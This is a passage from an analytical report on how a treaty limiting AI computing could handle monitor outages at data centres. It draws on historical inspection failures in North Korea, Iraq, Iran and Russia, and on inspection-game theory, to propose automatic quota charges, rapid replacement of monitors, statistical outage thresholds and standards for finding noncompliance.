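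The more serious loss came at the reactor, where North Korea began unloading fuel in May 1994 without letting inspectors select and secure certain rods for later measurement. Inspectors needed those rods to work out how much plutonium the reactor had made in the past. The agency offered three ways to preserve the evidence, and North Korea accepted none. By early June the evidence had been lost, even though inspectors were in the country during part of the unloading, and the agency called the loss irreversible. On 10 June its board suspended all non-medical assistance to North Korea, which left the agency three days later.

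The agency still did not know whether North Korea had separated grams or kilograms of plutonium before the dispute. Its reports also do not explain who or what broke the seals.

### Iraq, 1997

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave a Special Commission, UNSCOM, the job of removing Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. The commission also monitored factories that could make such weapons again. Some of its cameras sent pictures to a monitoring centre, and its air samplers collected traces of chemicals on cassettes that inspectors had to change regularly.

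On 29 October 1997 Iraq decided to expel the commission's American staff. The inspection teams would not work without their American members, so inspections stopped. A week later the commission's head, Richard Butler, told the Security Council that Iraq had apparently moved important equipment out of the cameras' view and might also be tampering with the cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Official Suspects Iraq of Using Halt in Inspections to Hide Equipment*.

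Iraq's foreign minister replied the next day in a letter that the country's chargé d'affaires forwarded to the council (Hasan, 1997, *Letter dated 6 November 1997 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.*). The minister admitted that Iraq had moved equipment, saying it feared an American attack like the missile strike of 1993. He said Iraq would return everything afterwards and inspectors could then check it. He denied any tampering but reported that a rocket engine had accidentally exploded during a permitted test, damaging several Iraqi cameras and one of the commission's.

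Butler said in the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Special Commission on Iraqi Disarmament* (1997) that some of his staff's screens had gone dark and that, as of 7 November, Iraq was turning the lights back on. When it did, his deputy Charles Duelfer said, "there was nothing there". Butler did not know how many other sites still had a blocked view. Iraq had also stopped a team from changing an air sampler's cassette. Some monitored sites could have switched to making chemical weapons within days, and nobody could have detected it without the samplers.

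The remaining evidence soon ran out. At the United Nations' *UNSCOM Briefing* (1997) of 11 November, Butler said he was worried about what Iraq might do during the gap in monitoring and mentioned two fermenters missing from biological sites. At the *UNSCOM Briefing* (1997) of 13 November, a reporter asked whether Iraq could now arm itself faster. Butler replied that he could not say, "because we can't see".

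The Security Council condemned the expulsion on 13 November, and most of the commission's staff left for Bahrain. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq and Russia reached an agreement a week later that let the full staff return, and inspections resumed on 22 November, 24 days after Iraq's decision. Butler went to Baghdad in December, partly to assess whether Iraq had used the equipment for forbidden purposes in the meantime (Butler 1997).

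That question is hard to answer, because monitors cannot tell from returned equipment where it has been. It should have been easier to check whether the test explosion damaged the camera, since the test stand and the damaged Iraqi cameras were available as evidence. Iraq formally notified the monitors of the accident on 6 November, a day after Butler's complaint. The timing looks bad, but the notice may have been prompt, since the foreign minister's letter did not give the date of the explosion.

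### Karaj, 2021, and the cameras removed in 2022

Iran's workshop at Karaj made rotor tubes and bellows for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and four IAEA cameras filmed the production. On 23 June 2021 an apparent sabotage attack damaged the workshop, and Iran blamed Israel. Iran first suggested that it had foiled the plot, but satellite images later showed pieces of the roof missing. Iran took the cameras down and did not let inspectors see them until 4 September, 73 days after the attack.

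The inspectors found one camera destroyed, one badly damaged and two apparently intact, according to BNN Bloomberg's (2021) account of the IAEA's report. The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing, and the IAEA (2021) said in November that it did not have even fragments of them.

Iran said the attack had destroyed the recording too. An unnamed Iranian official gave this account in Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA's Account of Camera Memory at Iran's Nuclear Site*, and the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran repeated it in December. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi found it "very strange" that the memory unit had disappeared, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*.

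Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021) reported that some Iranians thought hackers had used the cameras to help the attackers. Grossi called this absurd, because the cameras were tamper-proof and could not send data out once they were installed. A country that has just suffered sabotage might still reasonably want to inspect foreign equipment before accepting more of it.

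The agency asked Iran in September to let it replace the cameras before production resumed. *Iran reneges on IAEA access to site where cameras were damaged* quotes an agency statement that Iran let inspectors service equipment elsewhere that month, but not at the Karaj workshop. Two months later the agency still could not tell whether production had restarted. In December the two sides agreed that Iranian security and judicial officials would examine a sample camera while inspectors watched, and that the agency would install new cameras in the workshop before the end of the month (IAEA, 2021). That left a gap of about six months in camera monitoring.

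The missing recording probably mattered less at the time than it seemed to, because Iran was already keeping the agency's camera footage under seal and had not agreed to let inspectors watch it. Destroying one recording would have helped Iran only if it expected to hand over the rest one day. The inspectors never learned what happened to the unit or how many centrifuge parts Iran made in those months.

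Iran openly took a more damaging step in June 2022, when it removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras after the agency's board criticised it for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Until then, Iran had let inspectors service their equipment every three months (IAEA, 2022), so a later agreement could still have released the recordings. The 27 cameras made no new recordings after their removal.

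In May 2025 the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and could not restore it. The following month its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, which lost track of the enriched uranium as well. No later agreement can fill in the years without footage, so inspectors could count every centrifuge Iran showed them and still not know how many it had made.

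### The Russian stations, 2019

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear corporation. Radiation briefly rose in a nearby city. Outside analysts concluded that Russia had probably been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile.

Russia hosts seven of the test-ban network's radionuclide stations. The two nearest to the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data on 10 August. By 13 August, Zalesovo, Peleduy and Bilibino had also stopped, bringing the total to five, according to the Arms Control Association. Russian officials told the test-ban organisation that the stations had "communication and network issues", as Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) reported.

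The timing made analysts suspicious. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* takes the dates from a computer simulation of the radioactive cloud that Lassina Zerbo, the head of the CTBTO, had published.

| Station | Cloud due in the simulation | Last data |
|---|---|---|
| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August |
| Kirov | 11 August | 10 August |
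| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August |
| Bilibino | Possibly 15–18 August | 13 August |

The two stations that kept working, Ussuriysk and Kamchatka, were not near the cloud's path, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019).

*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack 2019) reports a calculation by the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress showing that five stations were extremely unlikely to go silent independently within days of each other. As a rough check, suppose each station loses contact twice a year on average, at random times. The chance that at least five of the seven stations would lose contact in the same four days is about one in ten million. Even at ten interruptions a year each, it is about one in 5,000.

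The calculation rules out a coincidence, but not an innocent common cause. A single fault in a shared network could cut off all five stations, and Russia had blamed the network. It cannot show whether a link broke or someone ordered the stations disconnected.

Some of the later evidence favours the innocent explanation. By 20 August Peleduy and Bilibino were sending data again and filling in the missing days, so their instruments had apparently kept recording. Zerbo praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators. However, The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019) noted that Bilibino is in the Far East, a long way from the accident. Zerbo's announcement did not cover Dubna, Kirov or Zalesovo, the three stations that the cloud was expected to reach first.

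On the same day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, offered a different defence, saying that sending the data was voluntary and that the test-ban organisation had no mandate over weapons development (Webb 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*). A spokesperson for the organisation agreed that data sharing was "not binding" because the treaty had not entered into force (Finnegan 2019, *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*). Russia therefore faced no formal consequences. Ryabkov would not have needed this argument if the network really had broken down, but governments often make a legal argument as well as a factual one.

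Even if Russia did cut off the stations, it was probably not hiding a violation of the test ban, because a reactor accident is not a nuclear test explosion. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought the likelier motive was to protect details of the missile's engine, since the mix of radioactive isotopes in the air can reveal how a reactor works. Cutting off the stations would also have had limited value, because the world's sensors were too dense for one country to hide such an event, according to Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute. Russia's own weather service later published several of the isotopes it had found. It remains unknown whether a fault or an order took the stations offline.

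### How many were disguised as accidents?

The table separates Iran's two episodes, because only the first involved a claimed accident.

| Case | How long | State's explanation | What helped to fill the gap | What followed | Open refusal or ambiguous failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1993–94 | Probably almost four months without pictures | A special legal status that limited inspections | Radiation measurements and samples | Aid suspended, and North Korea left the agency | Refusal, with unexplained broken seals |
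| Iraq, 1997 | 24 days | Fear of attack, and an accident for one camera | A visit to assess the moved equipment | Condemnation, then a negotiated return | Refusal, with one ambiguous camera |
| Karaj, 2021 | About six months | Sabotage destroyed the recording | Nothing that restored the footage | New cameras after a security check | Ambiguous at first, then a refusal to allow replacements |
| Iran, 2022 | Records lost for good | A response to the board's criticism | Only a new count, with no history | Lasting loss of knowledge about centrifuges | Refusal |
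| Russian stations, 2019 | About a week for two of the five | Network trouble, then no duty to send data | Stored data from two stations, and sensors elsewhere | No formal consequences | Ambiguous |

Most of the damage to monitoring came from open refusal. North Korea told the agency in advance what its inspectors could not do, Iraq announced its ban on Americans, and Iran openly removed the 27 cameras. In each case, inspectors knew that they had lost evidence and which state had deliberately caused the loss.

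Four failures remain ambiguous: the broken seals in North Korea, the damaged camera in Iraq, the missing recording at Karaj and the silent Russian stations. The Russian outage is the most likely of the four to have been staged, because it followed the cloud so closely. The rocket test in Iraq may well have damaged the camera by accident. Too little is known about the seals to judge whether anyone broke them on purpose, and the IAEA did not allege that anyone had.

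Karaj does not fit the definition of a staged failure, because the damage to the workshop was almost certainly real and Iran had no obvious reason to attack its own workshop. If Iran did anything improper, it took advantage of someone else's attack by removing the recording afterwards. Investigators could easily overlook this kind of opportunism after a real attack or accident if they took proof that the event was genuine as clearing the state of everything that happened afterwards.

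A state's response to a monitoring failure was often more informative than the failure itself. An honest operator with a broken camera normally benefits from a quick repair, because the repair ends the suspicion. Iran took 73 days to show inspectors the Karaj cameras, and longer to accept new ones. North Korea went almost seven months without an inspection. Delay does not prove concealment, since Iran and Iraq had both been attacked before and may have had security reasons for keeping inspectors away. But inspectors can measure a delay even if they never discover what caused an explosion.

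The simplest explanation for why these states refused openly, instead of pretending that something had broken, is that they were willing to accept the consequences. North Korea was using inspections as a bargaining chip in its talks with the United States, and Russia had no binding duty to send data. A compute treaty might attach heavy and automatic penalties to a refusal, which would make a faked accident more attractive by comparison. The small number of apparent fakes in the record is therefore only weak evidence that fakes would be rare under such a treaty.

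A faked accident interrupts monitoring only until inspectors arrive with spare parts, so a state that wants months without monitoring eventually has to refuse them entry, as Iran did at Karaj. Staged failures would therefore be most useful for violations that take hours or days.

### What four cases cannot show

A staged failure that fooled the inspectors would not be on this list, because they would have recorded it as a breakdown. Suppose that in the 1980s inspectors had visited one film-camera unit at each of the roughly 290 sites four times a year. At the failure rate reported for 1986, they would have found about 50 failed units a year, and chance would have made that number vary by about seven from year to year. One staged failure a year would have raised the average to 51, which is too small a change to notice by counting failures.

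The list is also biased in the other direction, because people look for sabotage where they already distrust the state. If the neutron fault in the IAEA's digital cameras had appeared only at a reactor in a country in dispute with the agency, many governments would probably have called it tampering. Some of the four ambiguous failures may be innocent too.

Four cases are too few to estimate how often states use monitoring failures as cover. Nobody knows how many equipment failures occurred in other countries at equally convenient moments without attracting attention. Some of the evidence is also confidential. The IAEA does not publish its results for each plant, and only states that have signed the test-ban treaty receive data from its monitoring stations. Inspectors may have privately suspected that many breakdowns were deliberate without being able to prove it.

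## How can a treaty make a staged failure pointless?

If inspectors can't tell a staged failure from a real one, a treaty that punishes only proven staging will rarely punish anyone. The parties can instead reduce what a state gains from an outage and impose a consequence for every outage, whatever its cause, so that staging one leaves the state worse off even when nobody can prove it.

### What a believable accident is worth

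*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) models a cheater who breaks the rules only if it expects to get away with it. Earlier models assumed that parties either followed the rules while snooping or would do anything at all. Aumann and Lindell thought that many companies and governments fall in between, because getting caught would embarrass them too much. A defender can deter such a *covert adversary* without stopping every attempt, as long as the chance of catching each one, called the *deterrence factor*, is high enough.

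Aumann and Lindell say only that a cheater may weigh the risk of getting caught against the benefit of cheating. Cankaya's draft turns this idea into the simple rule that the chance of getting caught, times the loss if caught, must exceed the gain.

A cheater who can plausibly blame an accident is less likely to be caught. To prevent this, Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol practically never accuse an honest party, because otherwise a caught cheater "can just claim that it is due to a protocol anomaly". They also require all the honest parties to agree on who cheated, so that they can punish the cheater. Unlike a cryptographic protocol, a building monitored by cameras and current sensors cannot meet both conditions.

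However, a state that stages an outage usually can't hide the outage. The inspectorate notices that the picture has gone black or the hashes have stopped, even if it never learns why. (A sensor that sends nothing except alarms is the exception, and would have to send regular signs of life too.) A cost that follows every outage, whatever its cause, is therefore almost certain to apply. Staging an outage is a bad deal if

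automatic cost + (chance of proof × penalty) > gain

A *site-day* is the computing that the whole illustrative site can do in a day. The site's yearly research quota is 20% of its computing, or 73 site-days. If the state stages a 72-hour outage of the whole site and uses all the chips for forbidden research, it gains three site-days. The chances of proof in the table are assumptions.

| What the treaty provides | Gain | Automatic cost | Chance of proof | Penalty needed |
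|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a penalty for proven staging | 3 site-days | 0 | 5% | Over 60 site-days |
| The same, with a better investigation | 3 | 0 | 20% | Over 15 |
| The same as the first row, but monitors return within six hours | 0.25 | 0 | 5% | Over 5 |
| Dark hours count as full use of the quota | 3 | 3 | 5% | Any |

A penalty of 60 site-days would take away more than four fifths of the year's quota, often on disputed evidence. The last row needs hardly any penalty, because everything the state could have computed has already been counted against it.

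The table assumes that an hour of forbidden research is worth no more than an hour of permitted research. If a banned kind of training were worth ten times as much, the gain would be 30 site-days. Even with the automatic charge, the penalty would have to exceed 540 site-days, or more than seven years of quota. Restoring the monitors within six hours would reduce the required penalty to 45 site-days, so quick repair helps most against the most serious violations.

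Taking back whatever was gained from a staged failure also helps. Aumann and Lindell remark that bank robbers are deterred less if they can keep the money when caught. The equivalent for a data centre would be the memory wipe described earlier.

### What theory says about punishing under noise

Game theorists have studied inspections since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned work on the subject. In an *inspection game*, an inspector decides how to check and another party decides whether to break the rules, each taking the other's reasoning into account.

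*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but risks a fine. Cheating stops paying when the chance of a check times the fine equals the fare. With an invented fare of €3 and fine of €60, inspectors have to check one passenger in 20.

His model of an arms control treaty adds false alarms, which also cost an honest state something. The state then prefers to comply if

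(detection probability × penalty) − (chance of a miss × gain) > false-alarm probability × cost of a false alarm

In the earlier example, excuses cut the chance of a finding to 18%. If cheating gains a state 100 and a caught state loses that gain, the penalty must exceed about 456 to deter cheating. It must exceed about 511 if an honest state also runs a 5% risk of losing 200 to a false alarm. Punishing honest states by mistake is unfair, and it also weakens deterrence because a state gains less from being honest.

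Avenhaus found that when false alarms are possible, steady compliance isn't stable in the basic game. If the state always complied, checks could only raise false alarms, so the inspector would stop checking and the state could cheat safely. Compliance becomes stable if the inspector announces its false-alarm probability in advance and sticks to it. The best choice is the lowest one that still makes detection likely enough to deter cheating. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) adds that an inspectorate can make such an announcement credibly, whereas a state that intends to cheat cannot.

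The parties to a compute treaty should probably publish their response to each type of outage in advance and carry it out every time. If the response were discretionary, it would probably weaken after a few years of harmless failures, and a cheater could then exploit this by staging one.

The main assumption that fails here is that inspectors resolve every false alarm unambiguously, at a fixed cost, after which the game continues. It fails because an outage may never be explained. Avenhaus and Krieger also distinguish inspection games from the control of random accidents, where nobody acts strategically. In a data centre, accidents and staged failures produce the same kind of event, so the inspectorate has to set one rule for both.

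Some officials dislike these models for assuming that a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating. The same reply would apply to a negotiator who found rules about staged failures insulting.

*Noncooperative collusion under imperfect price information* (Green and Porter, 1982) models a cartel whose firms agree to keep prices high but can't see how much the others sell. They see only the market price, which falls if a firm cheats or if demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed level, the firms start a price war of fixed length, then cooperate again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms know this but fight anyway, because cheating would become safe if they let low prices pass.

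A treaty must likewise impose consequences for an outage even when the inspectorate sincerely believes it was an accident. But it needs a different form of punishment. A price war hurts every firm, and the equivalent here would be to suspend the treaty and let both countries train whatever they like, which is a terrible response to a broken camera. A charge against one site's quota leaves the treaty in force.

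Later work on the cartel model seems to count against small charges for every outage. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), a blog post, quotes the economist Pearce's explanation that punishing a wider range of signals more mildly usually reduces efficiency, because a wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. The argument is weaker where an honest state can cover the charge from a reserve, but it is still a good reason to keep the severe penalties for signals that honest states rarely produce, such as refusing to admit inspectors or to hand over the broken unit. In the historical cases, conduct after a failure was often more informative than the failure itself.

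Research on cooperation supports leniency instead. In the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. The well-known strategy tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and so on. *When in Doubt*, a study based on a computer tournament with such mistakes, found that tit-for-tat did rather poorly and that generous strategies generally did well.

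*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared several remedies for noise, including generosity, which means letting some defections go unpunished, and contrition, which means accepting retaliation for one's own mistake without hitting back. Generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to noise, and contrition worked even better at restoring cooperation among players who had.

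A player who forgives too many defections no longer deters them. In the usual payoffs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points per round when both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. A defector thus gains 2 points from one defection and loses 3 from one retaliation. Retaliation deters only if it follows more than two thirds of defections, so a player can forgive at most a third. Timmermans (2021), in *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, similarly finds that the most forgiving strategies generally do best under noise but are also easier to exploit.

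Contrition suits a treaty in which the United States and China monitor each other. If an American monitor fails in a Chinese data centre, China should accept the charge and not invent a reason to charge an American site in return. This works because both governments can see that the monitor failed. It would work less well for a false alarm, where the accused state has done nothing and sees no mistake to make up for.

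Two assumptions of repeated-game models fail for a compute treaty. Wu and Axelrod treat noise as random error, but a state can cause an outage on purpose and time it for when it is worth most. Aumann and Lindell also worried about cheaters choosing their moment, and their stronger definitions make the cheater decide before it learns what is at stake. A treaty can't force that, so negotiators have to set the charge high enough to deter an outage at the most valuable moment. Repeated-game models also assume that each round is small compared with the future. A hidden training run that gave one country a decisive lead might be worth more than all the later rounds together, in which case the threat of retaliation in those rounds would not deter it.

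### How many outages are too many?

An example from Aumann and Lindell shows why a single outage proves so little. If a cheater rigs a coin to land on 1 twice as often as on 0, no single toss is evidence of cheating. Only a series of tosses can reveal it, just as only a series of outages can reveal cheating under a treaty.

Suppose a site is expected to have four serious outages a year, such as losing cover for a whole hall. If they happen independently at an average rate of *m* a year, the chance of exactly *n* in one year follows the Poisson distribution:

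chance of *n* outages = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*n* / *n*!

For *m* = 4, the chance of ten or more outages is about 0.8%, so a treaty could use ten as the limit that triggers a closer look. The table shows how often a site would reach that limit if the state added staged outages to the accidental ones.

| Outages a year | Chance of ten or more in a year | Average wait until a year with ten or more |
|---|---|---|
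| 4 accidental | 0.8% | 123 years |
| 4 accidental, 1 staged on average | 3% | 31 years |
| 4 accidental, 2 staged | 8% | 12 years |
| 4 accidental, 4 staged | 28% | 3.5 years |
| 4 accidental, 6 staged | 54% | Under 2 years |

The last column is close to what statisticians call the *average run length*. In *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992), Avenhaus and Okada showed that when checks repeat indefinitely and the parties care less about distant payoffs, the inspector can choose a test using only its average run length under legal behaviour, which should be long, and under illegal behaviour, which should be short. By that standard the test is good against a state that stages six outages a year but almost useless against one that stages a single outage, so the charge for each outage has to deter the occasional cheater.

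The 0.8% chance also applies to each site separately. If the treaty covers 200 honest sites, one or two of them will reach ten outages in an average year, and the chance that at least one does is about 80%. If two of the 200 were instead staging six outages a year, the test would flag about one of those two, along with one or two honest sites, so most flagged sites would still be honest.

Raising the limit to 13 would cut the chance of flagging any honest site to about 5% a year. But a site that doubled its outages from four to eight would then reach the limit in only 6% of years instead of 28%. The lower limit is better if reaching it leads only to a technical review and a thorough equipment check, and the higher one is better if governments will be notified.

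The expected number of outages also has to be right for each site. If half of the 200 sites have two outages a year on average and the other half have six, the overall average is still four, but about eight honest sites a year would reach ten. Nearly all of these would be in the half with more outages, perhaps because of a worse electricity supply. The parties would therefore need a record of outages at each site.

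The timing of outages can provide evidence that their number doesn't. The parties could list the periods in which an outage would be most useful to a cheater, such as the week after a delivery of new chips. If these make up 10% of the year, the probability that at least three of a site's four outages fall in them by chance is about 0.4%. Analysts have to draw up the list before they look at the outages, because almost any date comes shortly after some notable event. For the Russian stations that stopped sending data in 2019, the simulated path of the radioactive cloud provided such a list.

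Clustering is harder to interpret, because genuine failures cluster too. A cluster should worry inspectors when the devices have nothing in common, such as the paired camera and seal on a door. If each device fails on average once in five years and the failures are independent, a site with 500 such pairs would see both devices in a pair fail on the same day about once in 18 years. Three of these double failures in a year would need an explanation, though the cause could still be innocent, such as a flood.

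The access records that Cankaya wants kept can narrow the search further. A technician who is on site 10% of the time should, by chance, be there at the start of about one outage in ten. The odds of being there for six out of ten by chance are about one in 7,000. But a clumsy technician, or one whose job is to service the monitors, would produce the same record. Inspectors could move the person to other work and see whether the outages stop.

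### What should follow every outage

The charge for dark hours described earlier, which counts every uncovered chip as fully busy with restricted research, suits this purpose because it is measured in the same unit as the gain from a staged failure. The parties therefore don't need to agree on what a day of forbidden research is worth in dollars. Unlike false alarms in Avenhaus's model, the charge doesn't shrink the margin between honesty and cheating, because a state that stages an outage is charged in full for it, on top of any charges for accidents.

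How the parties compensate honest sites for accidental outages affects whether staging one is worthwhile. Suppose a site is charged one site-day for each serious outage, and the average honest site has four a year. Forgiving the first ten outages each year would, like any generous failure budget, let a site with four accidents stage six more without being charged. If the treaty instead gives each site a fixed credit of four site-days a year, the average honest site breaks even, and every staged outage still adds a full site-day to the charge. Sites with fewer outages than expected would come out ahead, which rewards good maintenance.

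Deducting quota for an outage does little to deter a state from exploiting a real accident. Once the quota is gone, the state may as well use the unmonitored hours for restricted research. This does no harm if the treaty caps the amount of such research, but a ban on a particular kind of training has to rely on the rule against starting large jobs during an outage and on checks afterwards.

Replacing failed monitors quickly limits what even an opportunist can do. To replace them within six hours instead of three days, the inspectorate would need to keep spares in a sealed cabinet on site. If 1,000 monitors had 200 breakdowns a year and spares were delivered every 30 days, 27 interchangeable spares would last until the next delivery about 99% of the time.

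The monitored state will want to check the spares for hidden spying equipment, which could take months if it waits until a monitor fails. It could check them beforehand with a method from Aumann and Lindell's protocol, in which one party prepares several copies of a scrambled program and the other picks one at random to use, opening the rest first to check them. For monitors, the inspectorate could deliver ten identical units, and the state would pick one at random to put in the cabinet and take the other nine apart. If the inspectorate had rigged one unit, the state would have a 90% chance of finding it, assuming its engineers can recognise a rigged unit. That is plausible for a camera housing and much less so for a complex chip.

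Spares also make a crash a weaker excuse. Aumann and Lindell considered whether a party whose computer crashes halfway through a protocol should count as a cheater. They argued that an honest party can save its work to disk, restart and carry on, so a crash that also destroys the disk at the critical moment would be highly suspicious. They also offered a stricter definition under which an honest party that merely stops is never accused, but warned that meeting it could be too demanding. A treaty could follow both ideas by treating an interruption as routine if the stored record survives, and closely examining any failure that also destroys the record. Under that rule, the missing recording at Karaj would have been examined closely.

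Next, both sides should examine the broken unit together, because the monitored state could remove signs of tampering and the inspectorate could add some. They could photograph the unit in place and lock it in a container that opens only with both sides' keys. A laboratory would then compare it with an identical working unit while engineers from both sides watched. It would help if the parties had deliberately broken a few dozen units before the treaty began, for example by cutting their power or overheating them, to learn what each kind of damage looks like.

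The examination should also produce evidence that persuades outsiders. In Aumann and Lindell's basic model, the honest parties know who cheated but can't prove it to a judge. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the model so that whoever detects cheating receives a certificate that it can publish without revealing its own secrets. Nobody can forge the certificate to frame an innocent party. A monitor could similarly keep a log of its voltage, temperature and any opening of its case, signed by two separate chips, one trusted by each side, so that neither government could invent an entry alone. But if somebody smashes a camera, it can't produce signed evidence of who did it.

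A failed monitor must be replaced the same day, without waiting to learn why it failed. The IAEA took about two years to find out that neutrons were disabling its digital cameras, and a data centre can't go unmonitored for that long. Examining the failed monitor still raises the chance of proving that the failure was staged.

The last step is an automatic inspection after every serious outage. Because the inspection is routine, it implies no accusation, and the monitored state can't treat it as an insult. Avenhaus and Krieger model the gain from a violation as growing with the time until detection while the penalty stays fixed, so a promise to inspect by a set date limits the gain. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds a *critical time*, the longest that detection can take and still serve the agreement's purpose. For the whole site and a limit of 10²⁵ operations, the critical time was 69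 hours.

For smaller outages, inspecting a random sample is enough, as on the Munich trains. Suppose a state stages a one-day outage in a hall of 10,000 chips, which gains it 0.1 site-days. If the penalty for a proven violation is five site-days and an inspection finds proof half the time, inspecting one such outage in 25 makes the expected penalty equal to the gain (0.04 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.1). If the hidden work is worth ten times as much, inspectors have to visit 40% of these outages. The two sides should draw the sample together, using random numbers from both, so that neither can steer inspectors towards or away from a hall.

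### Honest operators and saboteurs

Operators could reasonably object that automatic quota deductions penalize those who have done nothing wrong, especially those with unreliable electricity or little money for maintenance. If each outage led to a deduction of one site-day, a site with 12 accidental outages a year would lose 16% of its research quota, compared with 5% for a site with four.

The operator of a cluster worth $4 billion can afford batteries and spare cameras, and the charge gives it a reason to buy them. Under the earlier rules, a power cut that also stops the chips incurs no charge. For smaller sites, the treaty could pay for the batteries, which would probably cost less than the disputes they prevent. The treaty could also adjust the fixed credit to local conditions, but a state could then inflate its credit by staging outages during the trial period. The credit should therefore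 depend on something the operator can't easily influence, such as the regional grid's record of power cuts, and decline as the equipment improves.

A more difficult objection is that automatic penalties for outages give outsiders a reason to break monitors. A rival government that wanted to slow a country's research would only have to cause outages in that country's data centres. Ten site-wide outages of 72 hours would use up 30 of the 73 site-days in the quota, or 41%. A third country or a group that opposed the treaty might do the same to try to wreck it. The inspectorate is the most awkward suspect, since it supplied the devices and may want an excuse for an inspection.

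The charge should therefore never benefit the inspectorate's side directly. If one government's lost quota went to the other, each would gain from faults in the equipment it had installed. Even if the quota disappeared, the rival would gain relative to the government that lost it, so the inspectorate should also lose something with each outage, for example by paying for the new unit and giving up one of its optional inspections. Using devices from different suppliers also helps, because a government that sabotaged its own product would leave the other supplier's device running.

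Refunding the charge whenever the monitored state proves sabotage would let that state avoid it by staging the sabotage. Investigators would then have to decide who cut a cable, which may be even harder than deciding whether it failed by itself.

A better rule bases the refund on what the chips did during the outage. If outside power readings or an audit of hashes from the working taps account for nearly all the chips' time, the inspectorate returns most of the charge, whether a rival's agent, a storm or the operator's own staff caused the outage. A sabotaged state can recover its quota by opening its records, without identifying the saboteur.

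The refund would fail if the saboteur also destroyed that evidence. To limit the damage, the parties could cap the total that a site can lose to outages in one year, at perhaps a fifth of its quota. Once a site reached the cap, further outages would not reduce its quota, so the treaty would have to replace the charge with inspectors who stay at the site until the monitors are reliable again. A state that was staging the failures would find the inspectors much worse than losing more quota, but a state that was not staging them would at least have witnesses.

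## When does a gap count as noncompliance?

The charges, shutdowns and inspections described so far can follow an outage without anyone accusing the monitored state. A finding of noncompliance is a formal accusation, and it can end the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one side of a two-party treaty may suspend or terminate it if the other commits a *material breach*, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The parties therefore need to agree how serious a gap must be, and what the state must have done about it, before anyone may call it noncompliance.

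### Proving a breach and failing to exclude one

The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines noncompliance as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. This definition gives little help in deciding whether a broken camera counts, and the glossary has no legal status, according to its foreword. By 2022 the agency's Board of Governors, the 35 governments that oversee it, had found six states in noncompliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, finds it surprising that nobody had settled on a definition by then. He takes the term to mean a material breach, serious enough to concern the UN Security Council.

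The IAEA's Statute covers clear cases of noncompliance. Inspectors report them to the director general, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that the state has not complied, it calls on the state to correct the violation immediately and reports the matter to the Security Council and the General Assembly.

Paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model for safeguards agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons, lets the IAEA's Board make the same report it would make for noncompliance if the agency cannot confirm that safeguarded material has not been diverted to weapons. Carlson, drawing on a review of the negotiations, explains that the drafters doubted the agency would ever prove diversion, since inspectors were unlikely to find a finished bomb, and wanted the Board to be able to act when serious suspicion remained.

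Suppose a locked cage holds 400 chips. If a camera films a crew loading 50 of them onto a truck at night, the inspectorate can prove a breach. If the camera and the seal both fail for a month and the state then refuses a recount, the inspectorate can't prove that any chips are missing, but it can't rule that out either.

Not every such gap is a violation under paragraph 19. The Board must consider how much assurance the other safeguards provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A failed camera followed by a prompt and complete recount would fall well short of a violation.

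How sure the Board has to be is less clear. Carlson says the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, meaning that the accusation is more likely true than not. He adds that the Board cannot infer diversion just from not knowing what happened. Yet an agency can easily be unable to rule out something it thinks unlikely.

Suppose, as before, that one site in 100 cheats. If cheating sites lose their monitors no more often than honest ones, a gap leaves the chance that a given site is cheating at 1%. If they lose them ten times as often, the chance rises to about 9%. In both cases the inspectors have lost their assurance, but the site is probably honest. Now suppose the inspectors ask to recount the chips, and half of cheating states would refuse, compared with one honest state in 100. A refusal would raise the chance from 9% to about 83%. These refusal rates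 are invented, but the example shows why a state's conduct after a gap can meet a standard that the gap alone cannot.

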